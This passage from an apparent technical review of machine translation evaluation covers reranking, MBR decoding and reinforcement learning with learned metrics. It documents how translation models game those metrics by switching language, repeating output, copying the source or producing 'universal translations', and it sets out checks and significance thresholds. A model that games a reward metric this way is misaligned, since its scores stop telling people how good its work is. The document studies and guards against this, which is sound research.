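Training towards a metric can also bring real improvements. The *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025) describe Direct Quality Optimization, which trains a model on preferences taken from a QE metric. Human evaluation confirmed the improvements, and automatic metrics alone could not have shown that they were more than metric error.

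Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) report the largest gains, in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They generated up to 1,024 candidate translations with each of five Qwen2.5 models and used CometKiwi to choose among them. Four bilingual annotators then rated 50 English–Japanese segments per model under the ESA protocol.

| Model size (parameters) | ESA score, one candidate | ESA score, best of 1,024 |
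|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The sample is small, but every model improved, and the weaker ones improved most. That fits the formula, because a weak model's candidates probably vary more in quality. The annotators rated only the two extremes, so their scores cannot show how many candidates were worth drawing. Scores on learned metrics kept rising up to 1,024 candidates, while BLEU and chrF++ peaked at around 16 to 32. In the simple model, going from 32 to 1,024 candidates takes 32 times as many translations and increases the gain by a little over half. For Icelandic, which the models handled badly, more candidates seem to have made the output worse, because CometKiwi gave high scores to text that mixed languages.

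### Getting candidates more cheaply

Drawing hundreds of candidates is slow. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, producing 512 candidates took an average of 53.5 seconds per segment and choosing among them by MBR decoding took 1.4 seconds, so speeding up the choice saves very little time. Their method, QUIT, draws eight candidates at a time and keeps track of the best score so far. In its main setting, it checks that score after every eight batches and stops if it has varied by no more than 0.001 over those batches. Stopping early made QE reranking 3.4 to 4.1 times faster and MBR decoding 1.5 to 2.7 times faster, with little change in most automatic scores.

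One of their results suggests that the extra candidates sometimes made the translations worse. With Hy-MT2, a strong translation model, a version of QUIT that could stop after 32 candidates lowered the CometKiwi score on the WMT24 texts from 0.837 to 0.829. Yet chrF++ rose from 47.7 to 48.8, and the score from a GEMBA judge improved from −2.37 to −2.03 (0 is best). For Qwen3, a weaker translator, stopping early on the WMT25 texts made the GEMBA score slightly worse. This isn't conclusive without human ratings, but it is what one would expect if a strong model's candidates differ little in quality and the later ones mostly increase the chance of a CometKiwi error.

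Another way to save time is to draw better candidates. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) compared independent samples with sequential ones, where the model is given its earlier attempts and the instruction "Please translate again for a better version." With CometKiwi selecting from 30 candidates generated by Qwen3-32B, the error predicted by MetricX was 2.69 for sequential sampling and 3.01 for independent sampling, compared with 3.98 for a single translation. Giving the model only its first and latest attempts reduced the predicted error further, to 2.56.

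Human annotators found the sequential translations more fluent and better in style than the independent ones, but less accurate. The source text may lose influence as the model keeps revising its own wording. This is a problem in a competition because a reader who does not check the source can easily miss an error in a fluent translation.

### UvA-MT's pairwise judges at WMT26

In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) describe the University of Amsterdam's entry, which used sequential candidates. It chose between them with an LLM judge that compares two at a time, instead of a metric that scores each one separately. They reason that a judge can pick the better of two translations without having to score either on a consistent scale.

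For each source text, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each produced a translation and revised it seven times, seeing only the latest version at each revision. Gemini 3.5 Flash then judged every pair within each set of eight. LLM judges often favour whichever translation comes first (or second), so it judged each pair in both orders. If S[i, j] is 1 when candidate i wins with i shown first, −1 when it loses and 0 for a tie, the candidate's total is

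score[i] = the sum over j of S[i, j] − the sum over j of S[j, i]

A candidate that won in both orders earned two points. If the judge picked whichever came first, the two verdicts cancelled out. Finally, the judge compared each set's winner with the candidates in the other set, and the winner with the higher total became the submission. This took 142 comparisons per text, instead of the 240 needed for a full tournament among all 16 candidates.

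Before the competition, the team tested the judges on human-rated translations from WMT25. For each language pair, they used about 200 paragraphs, with eight randomly chosen translations of each. The table gives Kendall's τ and how often each method's first choice was also the human raters' favourite. Kendall's τ is 100 for a ranking identical to the human one and about 0 for a random one. Random guessing would find the favourite about 12.5% of the time.

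| Method | τ, English–Chinese | Favourite found | τ, English–Russian | Favourite found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, pairwise | 22.4 | 20.2% | 30.6 | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4, pairwise | 20.8 | 19.7% | 30.8 | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, pairwise | 16.7 | 21.7% | 22.4 | 29.5% |
| MetricX-24 XXL | 2.3 | 18.2% | 6.4 | 17.5% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 1.6 | 15.2% | 2.2 | 11.0% |

The pairwise judges were clearly better for Russian. For Chinese, they ranked the whole set better but were hardly better at identifying the favourite translation, which is what counts when a team submits only one. Gemini 3.5 Flash identified the favourite for 40 paragraphs and MetricX for 36.

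The test was also unusually difficult for the metrics. Many WMT25 teams had used QE metrics or MBR decoding to choose their output, and once a team has discarded the candidates that a metric scores low, that metric is less useful for distinguishing among the rest. CometKiwi's correlation of 0.43 in the WMT26 results is much higher, probably in part because that correlation gives more weight to pairs that differ greatly in quality. The test translations also came from up to 18 systems, whereas in the actual entry the judge mostly chose among successive revisions by one model.

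Pairwise judging still has the problem of selection, because a candidate can win through the judge's errors. The entry ran this risk by having Gemini 3.5 Flash make the final choice between its own translation and GPT-5.4's. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier findings that LLM judges tend to favour output from their own model family, and reversing the order of the two translations does not correct that bias.

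## Translation errors that learned metrics reward

Learned metrics overrate certain kinds of bad translation, and a system trained on their scores tends to produce them. Liu and colleagues found several of these kinds when they used MetricX, without reference translations, to train translation models. In one example, the task is to translate into Chinese an English sentence about USA Gymnastics and the US Olympic Committee wanting to make sport safe for athletes. MetricX scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is best.

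| Fault | Output | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | A translation into Korean | −2.36 |
| Untranslated text | The same content, reworded in English | −3.08 |
| Added content | A Chinese translation with an extra passage about athletes concentrating on training and competition | −2.05 |
| Repeated output | A Chinese translation given twice, with a heading between the copies | −2.91 |

The scale follows the MQM weights, so a score of −2.36 corresponds to two or three minor errors, but most Chinese readers could not read this text at all. XCOMET gave the Korean version 97.9 out of 100.

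Liu and colleagues don't report a score for a correct Chinese translation, so this example shows only that bad output can score close to the top. In a clearer example, a French sentence should have been translated into German, but MetricX gave −0.35 to an Italian translation and −0.37 to a French paraphrase. The highest possible score is 0, so a correct German translation could have scored at most 0.37 points higher.

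Repeating the output raises the score because MetricX and XCOMET read the source, the translation and any reference as one joined text. If a system writes its translation twice, the second copy sits where a reference would be and matches the first perfectly. A model with half a billion parameters learned to repeat its output every time, but models with eight billion parameters did not. The repeated translation in the table was also inaccurate, because it called USA Gymnastics a general sports association and never mentioned gymnastics.

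### Training on the score alone, and a repaired reward

Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX3-8B, an open multilingual model, with reinforcement learning. When MetricX was the only reward, the share of output in the wrong language rose from 7.7% to 92.4%. MetricX's input does not specify the target language, so switching to another language did not lower the model's reward.

Their repaired reward, r, has three parts:

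r = −25 if the output is in the wrong language

r = MetricX + 20 × F1 otherwise

F1 measures how completely the words of the source and the output correspond. A program represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and pairs a source word with an output word if the match is strong enough in both directions. If it finds a pairs between m source words and n output words, then

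P = a/n,  R = a/m,  F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Surplus words in the output lower P, and missing content lowers R.

Suppose a 20-word sentence has a 20-word translation, and the program finds 16 pairs. F1 is 0.8, which adds 16 points to the reward. If the system pads the translation to 32 words without adding pairs, F1 falls to 0.62 and the reward drops by 3.7 points. If it leaves out half the translation and loses eight pairs, F1 falls to 0.53 and the reward drops by 5.3 points. Padding would raise the total reward only if MetricX scored the longer version more than 3.7 points higher.

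The word-alignment score could also be gamed, because a word copied from the source matches itself very well. A model can raise its score by leaving source words in its translation, and the language identifier often missed these mixed-language translations. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second program that finds passages in another language and masks them before the reward program checks the language and aligns the words.

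The table compares the versions. XCOMET was given a reference translation here, and any output in the wrong language received the minimum score. The last two columns cover translation out of the main test languages, and the human references averaged 62 tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Reward used in training | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
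| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The language check removed the worst fault, but without word alignment, the XCOMET score rose by five points while spBLEU, a multilingual version of BLEU, fell by three. Anyone relying on XCOMET would have picked this version as the best of the four. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in spBLEU to added content. The average output lengths only partly support this, since the original model's output was even longer and still had a higher spBLEU.

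They chose the weight of 20 by trying six values on separate validation texts. Raising the weight from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.9 to 19.7 but worsened the MetricX score from −4.4 to −5.3. At 25, all three metrics were worse than at 20. They used spBLEU to choose the weight because training on a learned metric can inflate learned metrics in general. This was sensible, but it means spBLEU is not a fully independent check on the finished model.

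Scores not used in training provide better evidence. Gemini 3 Flash, judging with access to reference translations, gave the original model an average score of 57.3 and the trained model 67.0. Native speakers also compared the two models' translations, shown in random order.

| Language pair | Trained model better | Equal | Original model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani–Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
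| English–Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

So the complete reward improved the translations, at least for these two language pairs. The native speakers did not see output from the version without word alignment, so the evidence for including word alignment still comes only from automatic scores.

### Why copying the source did not pay at WMT25

Copying the whole source text failed to game CometKiwi-XL, the quality estimation (QE) metric in AutoRank. Kocmi and colleagues also tested partial copies, replacing the beginning of each human reference with the same share of the source text. In a second version, they deleted the beginning without replacing it.

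| Share of the reference removed | Source text in its place | Nothing in its place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| All | 0.23 | not tested |

Copied text scored no higher than a gap, and sometimes slightly lower. In the real submissions, too, the amount of copied text was only weakly related to metric scores. The strongest positive correlation was 0.06, for XCOMET, and the correlation for CometKiwi-XL was negative.

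Liu and colleagues, however, report that a QE metric can give a perfect score to output that repeats the source sentence. This may be partly because they used a different metric, but CometKiwi also has trouble with output in the wrong language. In *MSLC25*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) took 18 Japanese texts meant to be translated into Chinese and gave metrics two bad versions of each, one entirely in English and one mixing English with Chinese. The 2022 CometKiwi scored the English version higher in 17 cases, and MetricX-25 did so in 16, even though it had a Chinese reference. All the older reference-based metrics scored the mixed version higher every time. The sample is small, and how a metric should score mixed text is debatable, but it is hard to justify giving the higher score to output with no Chinese in it.

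The two groups also looked at different faults. Kocmi and colleagues copied the source word for word, while the published examples from Liu and colleagues reword it or translate it into a third language. A metric that penalises exact copies could still accept a good translation into the wrong language, such as Korean.

Length is a less convincing explanation. The WMT25 segments had around 100 words or more, whereas Liu and colleagues worked with single sentences. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Penalizing Length* that QE metrics predict more errors as a translation gets longer, even if it contains none. That may be one reason the WMT25 references scored only 0.55, but it doesn't explain why a copy of the source scored so much lower than a reference of similar length.

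The most important difference is probably what the bad output was compared with. Kocmi and colleagues compared copying with a professional translation. In reinforcement learning, an output only has to score higher than the model's other attempts at the same sentence. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose language pairs that the model handled badly, with spBLEU scores between 1 and 20, so a fluent sentence in the wrong language could easily outscore a garbled one in the right language. If so, copying may raise the score of a weak system translating into a less common language, even though it is a poor strategy for a strong system. An organiser could test this by scoring both copied source text and a weak system's real output, then comparing the results.

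### Earlier findings: numbers, names and a hotel review

Researchers used optimisation to find faults in metrics before LLM translators became common. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used COMET to select among candidate translations between English and German, then examined the selections. They found that COMET was not sensitive enough to differences in numbers and names. Training it on additional synthetic examples did not fully remove the weakness.

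MBR decoding can choose a translation with a wrong number even when the number conflicts with every other candidate, which should count against it. Suppose nine candidates give a death toll of 15, while a tenth gives 50 and is better worded. If the metric subtracts 0.01 for the number and adds 0.02 for the wording, the system outputs 50.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation models on several metrics in turn, using minimum risk training, a method that makes high-scoring outputs more probable. For English–German, training on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The trained model produced the same German hotel review, which praised the location and the staff, for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. For another 386, it produced a copy that differed by one capital letter.

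BLEURT compares a translation with a reference, yet it gave the hotel review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when the reference was a wish for sunshine. Yan and colleagues call a text that scores highly against any reference a universal translation. They attribute this one partly to the many hotel reviews in the model's training data. A model trained to maximize another metric, BARTScore, produced long strings of "Mallorca!". BARTScore measures how probable a text is under a language model, and simple repetition is easy to predict.

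Combining BLEURT with COMET or with BERTScore, which compares texts word by word, prevented the collapse. Yan and colleagues caution that their method finds a flaw only if the other metrics do not share it. Training on BLEURT did not collapse for translation into English, so a metric that is safe in one direction may not be safe in the other.

COMET still has trouble with languages even when it has a reference. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used the 2022 version of COMET to score several kinds of output on the WMT23 English–Russian test set.

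| Output for English–Russian | COMET |
|---|---|
| An online system's Russian translation | 0.853 |
| The same system's Ukrainian translation | 0.797 |
| The same system's Chinese translation | 0.536 |
| Unrelated Russian sentences | 0.463 |
| Empty lines | 0.316 |

Output in Ukrainian instead of Russian scored only 0.056 lower. If a system wrote a tenth of its Russian test set in Ukrainian, its average score would fall by about 0.006. Empty lines did not score zero, and for Russian–English, an empty line outscored the system's actual translation in 5 of 1,724 cases.

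### Omissions and additions

Missing or added content is harder to spot than output in the wrong language, because the text may still read well. *AskQE* (2025) measured how much the scores of reference-free metrics drop for different planted changes. The table gives the MetricX results, with their sign reversed to match the scale used above.

| Planted change | English–Spanish | English–French | English–Hindi |
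|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym (minor) | −3.33 | −3.68 | −3.24 |
| Addition that affects the meaning (critical) | −2.52 | −2.90 | −4.14 |
| Omission (critical) | −3.46 | −3.73 | −4.60 |
| Altered meaning (critical) | −6.51 | −6.72 | −5.39 |

In Spanish and French, MetricX scored a critical omission barely lower than a synonym, and a harmful addition higher than a synonym. Training a system on such scores provides little incentive to keep every detail, and may penalize an unusual word more than an invented clause. For Hindi, MetricX ranked the changes sensibly.

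The length bias that Zhang and colleagues found could also encourage omissions, since a shorter translation gives the metric less text in which to predict errors. Consistent with this, output length fell from 83 to 40 tokens when Liu and colleagues trained on MetricX alone. But this is weak evidence, because most of that output was in the wrong language, and the number of tokens needed for the same content can vary by language.

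As part of its evaluation task, WMT invites researchers to look for such faults. In the 2026 edition, participants known as breakers submitted difficult examples by 16 July, the competing metrics scored them, and the breakers then analysed the results. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page includes QEbreak, Maksim Silchenko's audit of whether metrics treat omissions and additions differently. The audit was pre-registered, which normally means the researcher fixes the hypotheses and analysis before seeing the results. This matters because anyone who tries enough examples will find some that a metric gets wrong. The programme also lists Lisa Vasileva's challenge set on LLM translators that refuse to translate, write too much or invent content.

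### Checks on submitted translations

An organiser can run the first four checks below on every entry before computing any ranking. The fifth tests the metric itself.

1. Identify the language of every segment. Zouhar and colleagues recommend giving a COMET score of 0 to empty segments and to any in the wrong language before averaging. The identifier makes mistakes too, so it is worth running it on human translations first. At WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues flagged a system if more than 10% of its output for a language seemed to be in the wrong one. This caught 13 systems for Serbian in Latin script, but mostly because the tool confused Serbian with Croatian and Bosnian. When they converted the same texts to Cyrillic, it recognised them as Serbian. The flags for Marathi were more serious, since some of that output was partly or mainly Hindi. An identifier that does not distinguish dialects will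 also miss Standard Arabic submitted as Egyptian.

2. Compare lengths. Divide the length of each output by that of the reference or, if there is none, by the median length of the other systems' translations. For LLaMAX3-8B, the ratio of the averages was 0.64 after training on MetricX alone, 1.27 with the language check and 1.05 with the full reward. Very short and very long segments can cancel out in an average, so the organiser should look at both extremes.

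3. Measure copying. Kocmi and colleagues used the share of four-word sequences in the output that also occur in the source. Names and web addresses are legitimate copies, so the rate for human translations is a useful baseline. This check misses a reworded source, like the English version of the gymnastics sentence, but language identification should catch it.

4. Look for repetition, both within a segment and across the test set. Yan and colleagues used entropy for the second kind:

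   H = −the sum over all distinct outputs i of pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of segments for which the system wrote output i. If all 3,003 translations are different, H is log₂ 3,003, or 11.55, which was the value for the human references. The model trained on BLEURT had an entropy of 6.58, the same as choosing evenly among about 96 sentences. The count works best if it ignores capital letters and punctuation, because otherwise the two versions of the hotel review would count as different outputs.

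5. Test the metric on minimal pairs, meaning a good translation and a copy with one planted error, and count how often it prefers the good one. Including harmless changes such as synonyms shows whether the penalties are in proportion. *ACES* (2022) describes an automatic way to make pairs for omissions and additions, which is to translate both the full source and a version with a phrase deleted. The shorter translation has an omission when the metric compares it with the full source, and the longer one has an addition when the metric compares it with the shortened source. Native speakers should check the pairs. The instructions in *XQ-MEval* (2026), a dataset of planted errors, tell them to reject any pair in which something outside the marked error has changed. If a metric does badly on numbers, a simple program can compare the figures in the source and the output directly, but if it does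 badly on omissions, the organiser will probably need human judges who read the source.

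## Testing whether a higher score reflects better translation

These checks catch output that is obviously wrong, but a metric can also overrate a fluent, complete translation in the right language. Only human ratings can reveal this. In studies of systems optimised towards a learned metric, the gain in metric score has usually looked larger than the gain in human ratings. In some cases the human ratings stayed the same or even fell.

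### BLEURT and professional translators

Freitag and colleagues trained a translation model with 375 million parameters and drew 1,000 candidates for each sentence of the WMT21 news test, in both directions between English and German. They used MBR decoding with several metrics to choose among the candidates. The baseline was beam search, which searches for the translation with the highest probability under the model. Nine professional translators then marked errors under the MQM protocol.

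| English–German translation | BLEU | BLEURT | MQM penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with an earlier BLEURT | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| A second human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

Both BLEURT versions were significantly better than beam search, although BLEU fell by up to 8.9 points, so anyone relying on BLEU would have rejected a real improvement. With the newer BLEURT, major errors from terms that did not suit the context fell from 151 to 98, and major omissions from 18 to 7.

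Comparison with the human translation in the last row shows how much BLEURT overstated that improvement. Beam search scored 4.0 BLEURT points below the human translation, and MBR decoding gained 7.4 points over beam search. In the translators' ratings, MBR decoding closed only about 22% of the gap between beam search and the human translation (0.37 of 1.64 penalty points). The two scales need not be proportional, but BLEURT also wrongly placed MBR decoding above the human translation. Optimising towards the earlier version of BLEURT also raised the newer version's score above that of the human translation, so the inflation carried over to a related metric.

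The improvement also depended on the candidate translations. With a smaller model of 93 million parameters, MBR decoding raised BLEURT from 69.7 to 70.5, but professionals' ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 fell from 4.31 to 3.55. Even with the larger model, QE reranking lowered the human rating from 4.47 to 4.05 with one version of COMET-QE, a reference-free relative of COMET, and to 3.44 with another, although each version's own score rose sharply. Some of the selected translations were unrelated to the source. MBR decoding offers some protection against this, because an unrelated candidate resembles few of the others.

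### One metric or several

Three years later, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag ran a larger test with the large language model Gemini 1.0 Pro in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024). They drew 128 candidates per segment in 14 language pairs and chose among them with either a single metric or a combination of metrics. Their baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. The table gives averages over all 14 pairs. MetricX is an error score, so lower is better.

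| Method | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 49.3 |
| Reranking with CometKiwi-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.2 | 51.7 |

A team that optimised with MetricX and evaluated with XCOMET would have reported a gain of 3.2 points, but human raters found that methods using a single metric were generally no better than greedy decoding. They rated MBR with MetricX significantly worse for Chinese–English, and reranking with MetricX-QE significantly worse for English–Malayalam, although other learned metrics had scored both as significant improvements. The raters assessed 400 segments under MQM in each of six language pairs, and the same person scored every version of a given segment.

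In one Chinese example, a customer phones to ask whether an order has been sent, and the seller answers that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with either MetricX or XCOMET chose a translation in which the seller says the item is out of stock. The rater gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy. Both metrics scored it above the greedy translation, which had no accuracy errors, while CometKiwi-XXL gave it 0.70 and the greedy translation 0.83.

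Kovacs and colleagues suggest that earlier gains from MBR decoding came mostly from better fluency and style. Large language models already write fluently, so the remaining gains are smaller and the loss of accuracy can outweigh them. Their ratings fit this, since accuracy got worse in most language pairs. Another cause may be that MetricX, when used this way, is not given the source text, so an invented detail that appears in many candidates counts in their favour.

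Combining metrics worked better. For each metric, the program ranked the 128 candidates from 0 (best) to 127, then chose the candidate with the lowest average rank. If MetricX ranks a candidate 0 and two other metrics rank it 60, its average is 40, and it loses to a candidate that all three rank 10. The best combination included MetricX, COMET, BLEURT and several string metrics. The raters found its translations significantly better than greedy decoding overall, and it came first in five of the six pairs.

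A team that optimises with a dozen metrics may well submit better translations than a team that uses one, but it leaves the organiser few metrics that could give an independent score. Each translation had only one rater, so individual scores are less certain than the averages.

### Which segments cause the inflation

Pombal and colleagues compared two points at which a metric can influence a system, using WMT23 texts in both directions between English and German and between English and Chinese. In the first experiment, they used metrics to select the training data. Selecting with CometKiwi improved every score in all four directions, including BLEU, which suggests that much of the improvement was real. Selecting with XCOMET was less reliable. For English–German, the resulting model scored higher on the reference-free XCOMET than one trained on random data (63.0 against 61.2), but lower on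 BLEU (16.2 against 21.0) and COMET (65.5 against 69.3).

The second experiment applied MBR decoding to Tower-v2, a language model specialised in translation. For English–Chinese, using COMET to choose among 20 candidates raised the 7-billion-parameter version's COMET score by 1.16 points. With greedy decoding, the 70-billion version scored only 0.10 points higher than the 7-billion version. If these scores are taken at face value, choosing among 20 candidates improved translation more than ten times as much as a tenfold increase in model size.

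Pombal and colleagues then looked at individual segments. When they compared the two model sizes, COMET and chrF agreed on which translation was better for more than 70% of segments. When they compared MBR decoding with greedy decoding, agreement fell to around 63%. In about a third of segments, COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. Using BLEURT for the MBR decoding distorted COMET in the same direction, though less. The distortion also appeared when they compared COMET with human scores from WMT24 rather than with chrF.

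LLM judges have the same problem. When Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, an open model trained to grade text, to choose Chinese–English translations, the average rating it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0.

### MINTADJUST, a correction for interference

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which needs no human ratings. To correct COMET scores, it works as follows:

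1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET, and score each one with COMET and with four other metrics (chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX).
2. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees (here 1,000), to predict the COMET score from the other four.
3. Score every competing system with the four metrics, and use the predicted COMET score in place of the actual one.

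The last step does not use the actual COMET score. MINTADJUST therefore combines the other metrics so that they approximate COMET's scores on ordinary output. This removes inflation that only COMET has, but does not remove inflation that the other metrics share.

WMT24 provided a good test, because a Tower-v2 entry had used MBR decoding with COMET and led the automatic ranking in all 11 language pairs, though not the human one. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each score ranked this entry against its rivals. For each pair of systems, they tested whether one was better than the other, once with human ratings and once with the metric, and gave the metric this credit:

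credit = 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

Here p is the p-value of the test. If the human ratings give p = 0.02 and the metric gives p = 0.40, the credit is 0.62. Soft pairwise accuracy is the average credit over all pairs of systems.

| Score | All rivals | Strongest rivals |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| AutoRank method | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

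Against all rivals, MINTADJUST made almost no difference to accuracy (0.8278 compared with 0.8277), and against the strongest it helped slightly. The effect varied widely between language pairs. MINTADJUST raised accuracy from 0.55 to 0.60 for English–Japanese but lowered it from 0.81 to 0.72 for English–Ukrainian. A version trained on more systems, with only reference-based metrics as inputs, reached 0.866, but this figure is probably somewhat inflated because it was the best of 18 versions evaluated on the same data.

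In the other rows, switching from COMET to MetricX, or to an average of several metrics, ranked the entry no more accurately than COMET did, even though the entry had been optimised for COMET. If all the learned metrics overrate an entry, replacing one with another changes little. MINTADJUST also requires the organiser to know which metric a team used. It may be more useful as a warning than as a score, since a COMET score far above the predicted one suggests that a system was optimised for COMET.

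### How much of the gain is real

All three groups found that the metric used for optimisation rose most and that related learned metrics tended to rise with it. They differ on how much quality improved. Optimising for BLEURT clearly improved an ordinary translation model in 2021. For Gemini, optimising for a single metric generally brought no clear improvement, but optimising for a combination of metrics did improve its output. The share of a score gain that reflects better translation depends on the metric, the candidates and how good the system was to begin with, so an organiser can't apply a fixed discount to optimised scores. Real gains are common enough that an inflated score is no reason to dismiss an entry, but human ratings are needed to measure them.

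### How large a difference has to be

Even when nobody games a metric, small differences in score are weak evidence of which system people would prefer. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, estimated how large a difference has to be to reflect human preference, using a private collection of human judgements on 6,530 pairs of systems in 94 languages. For a given difference in score, they took the 300 pairs with the closest differences, counted how often people ranked the systems in the same order as the metric, and then fitted a smooth curve to the results.

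| Agreement with people | BLEU | chrF | COMET (2022) | CometKiwi (2022) | XCOMET-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.24 |
| 90% | never reached | 3.05 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.99 |

All scores are on a scale of 100. If a system gains 0.26 COMET points, people will agree about two times in three that it is better. The figures apply to averages over a whole test set, so someone reading a single page might well notice no difference.

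These thresholds are probably too low for a competition today. A lead of 2 BLEU points matched human judgement about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams had built them, as in a competition. Kocmi and colleagues therefore advise against using string metrics to compare unrelated systems. Counting score differences of any size, CometKiwi's agreement with human rankings also fell, from 84.3% of the pairs evaluated in 2019–2021 to 74.5% of those from 2022–2023, perhaps because newer systems are closer in quality. Almost none of the systems evaluated were large language models.

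The thresholds also assume that nobody optimised towards the metric or a relative of it. In the experiments by Kovacs and colleagues, reranking with MetricX-QE raised XCOMET-XXL by 2.1 points, which would normally mean 90% agreement that the output had improved. The raters judged it worse than greedy decoding. (The average covers 14 language pairs and the raters saw only six, but the conflict is too large to ignore.)

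### Scores that cannot be compared

Some apparent gains come from how the score is computed. BLEU counts matching words, so the result depends on what the program counts as a word. Splitting "rich-text" into two words in both the reference and the output, for example, changes the number of possible matches. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored the same output from one online system with several common settings, and BLEU for German–English ranged from 31.2 to 33.0. The translations were identical, yet the scores differed by 1.8 points, about the difference that Kocmi and colleagues associate with 75% agreement.

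Other settings change the score even more. The same system's English–Finnish output scored 22.0 with one reference and 25.3 with two. Some older systems replaced rare words with a placeholder, and a researcher who accidentally did the same to the reference would gain matches for every placeholder. In a simulation of this mistake, the Finnish score rose from 22.2 to 25.4.

Post released a program called SacreBLEU to end these discrepancies. It downloads the standard test sets and handles the references itself, so users cannot alter them. It also prints a short signature listing the settings, and BLEU scores with the same signature are comparable. SacreBLEU does not address the problem of systems tuned to BLEU.

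Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 papers published between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 98.8% reported BLEU, and 74.3% relied on it without any other metric or a human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their results with scores copied from earlier work, often without using SacreBLEU. Many also compared systems trained on different data and credited the difference in scores to their method. Changing the maximum length of training sentences from 60 to 120 word pieces raised one English–German system's score from 26.6 to 30.9 BLEU.

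The share of papers that tested for significance peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. The common test is the paired bootstrap, which draws a new test set of the same size from the original sentences, allowing repeats, and rescores both systems on it. The researcher does this about a thousand times and counts how often each system scores higher.

To show why the test matters, Marie and colleagues took the output of a strong Japanese–English system from WMT20 and replaced one sentence with a single word repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but the bootstrap found no significant difference, because a given sentence is missing from about 37% of the redrawn test sets, and on those the two versions tie. Conversely, Kocmi and colleagues point out that with enough sentences, almost any difference becomes significant, including one too small for people to notice.

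Later surveys suggest that practice has improved only partly. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) covers 345 papers from two leading conferences between 2020 and 2023. Only 10.4% used COMET, and under a quarter used any neural metric. *Pearmut* (2026) counts human evaluations in 108 translation papers from three conferences in 2025. Of the 81 papers that needed a human evaluation, 26 had one, and many of those improvised their protocol or did not describe it.

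### Checking a claimed gain

When a team cites a higher score as evidence that its new method improves translation, an organiser or reviewer can check the claim in five steps.

1. Find out which metrics influenced the system, and where. A metric may have filtered the training data, served as a reward, decided which version of the model to keep, or selected the final output. Relatives count too, so a team that reranked with CometKiwi has also compromised COMET and XCOMET.

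2. Score the output with a metric from a different family, and do the same for the system without the new method. The correlation between two metrics is a poor guide to whether they are independent. In the English–Chinese data of Pombal and colleagues, COMET correlated more strongly with chrF (0.67) than with CometKiwi (0.56), yet MBR decoding with COMET raised CometKiwi and lowered chrF. Similar training data is a better warning sign.

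3. Compare the size of the gain across families. The thresholds of Kocmi and colleagues put the differences on a common scale. In that same English–Chinese case, COMET rose by 1.16, which would normally mean over 90% agreement that the output was better. CometKiwi rose by 0.72, for over 85%. But chrF fell by 3.5, for over 90% agreement that it was worse. A conflict like this means that the claim is unproven. It doesn't mean that the translations got worse, since BLEU also fell sharply in the experiment where professional translators preferred the BLEURT output.

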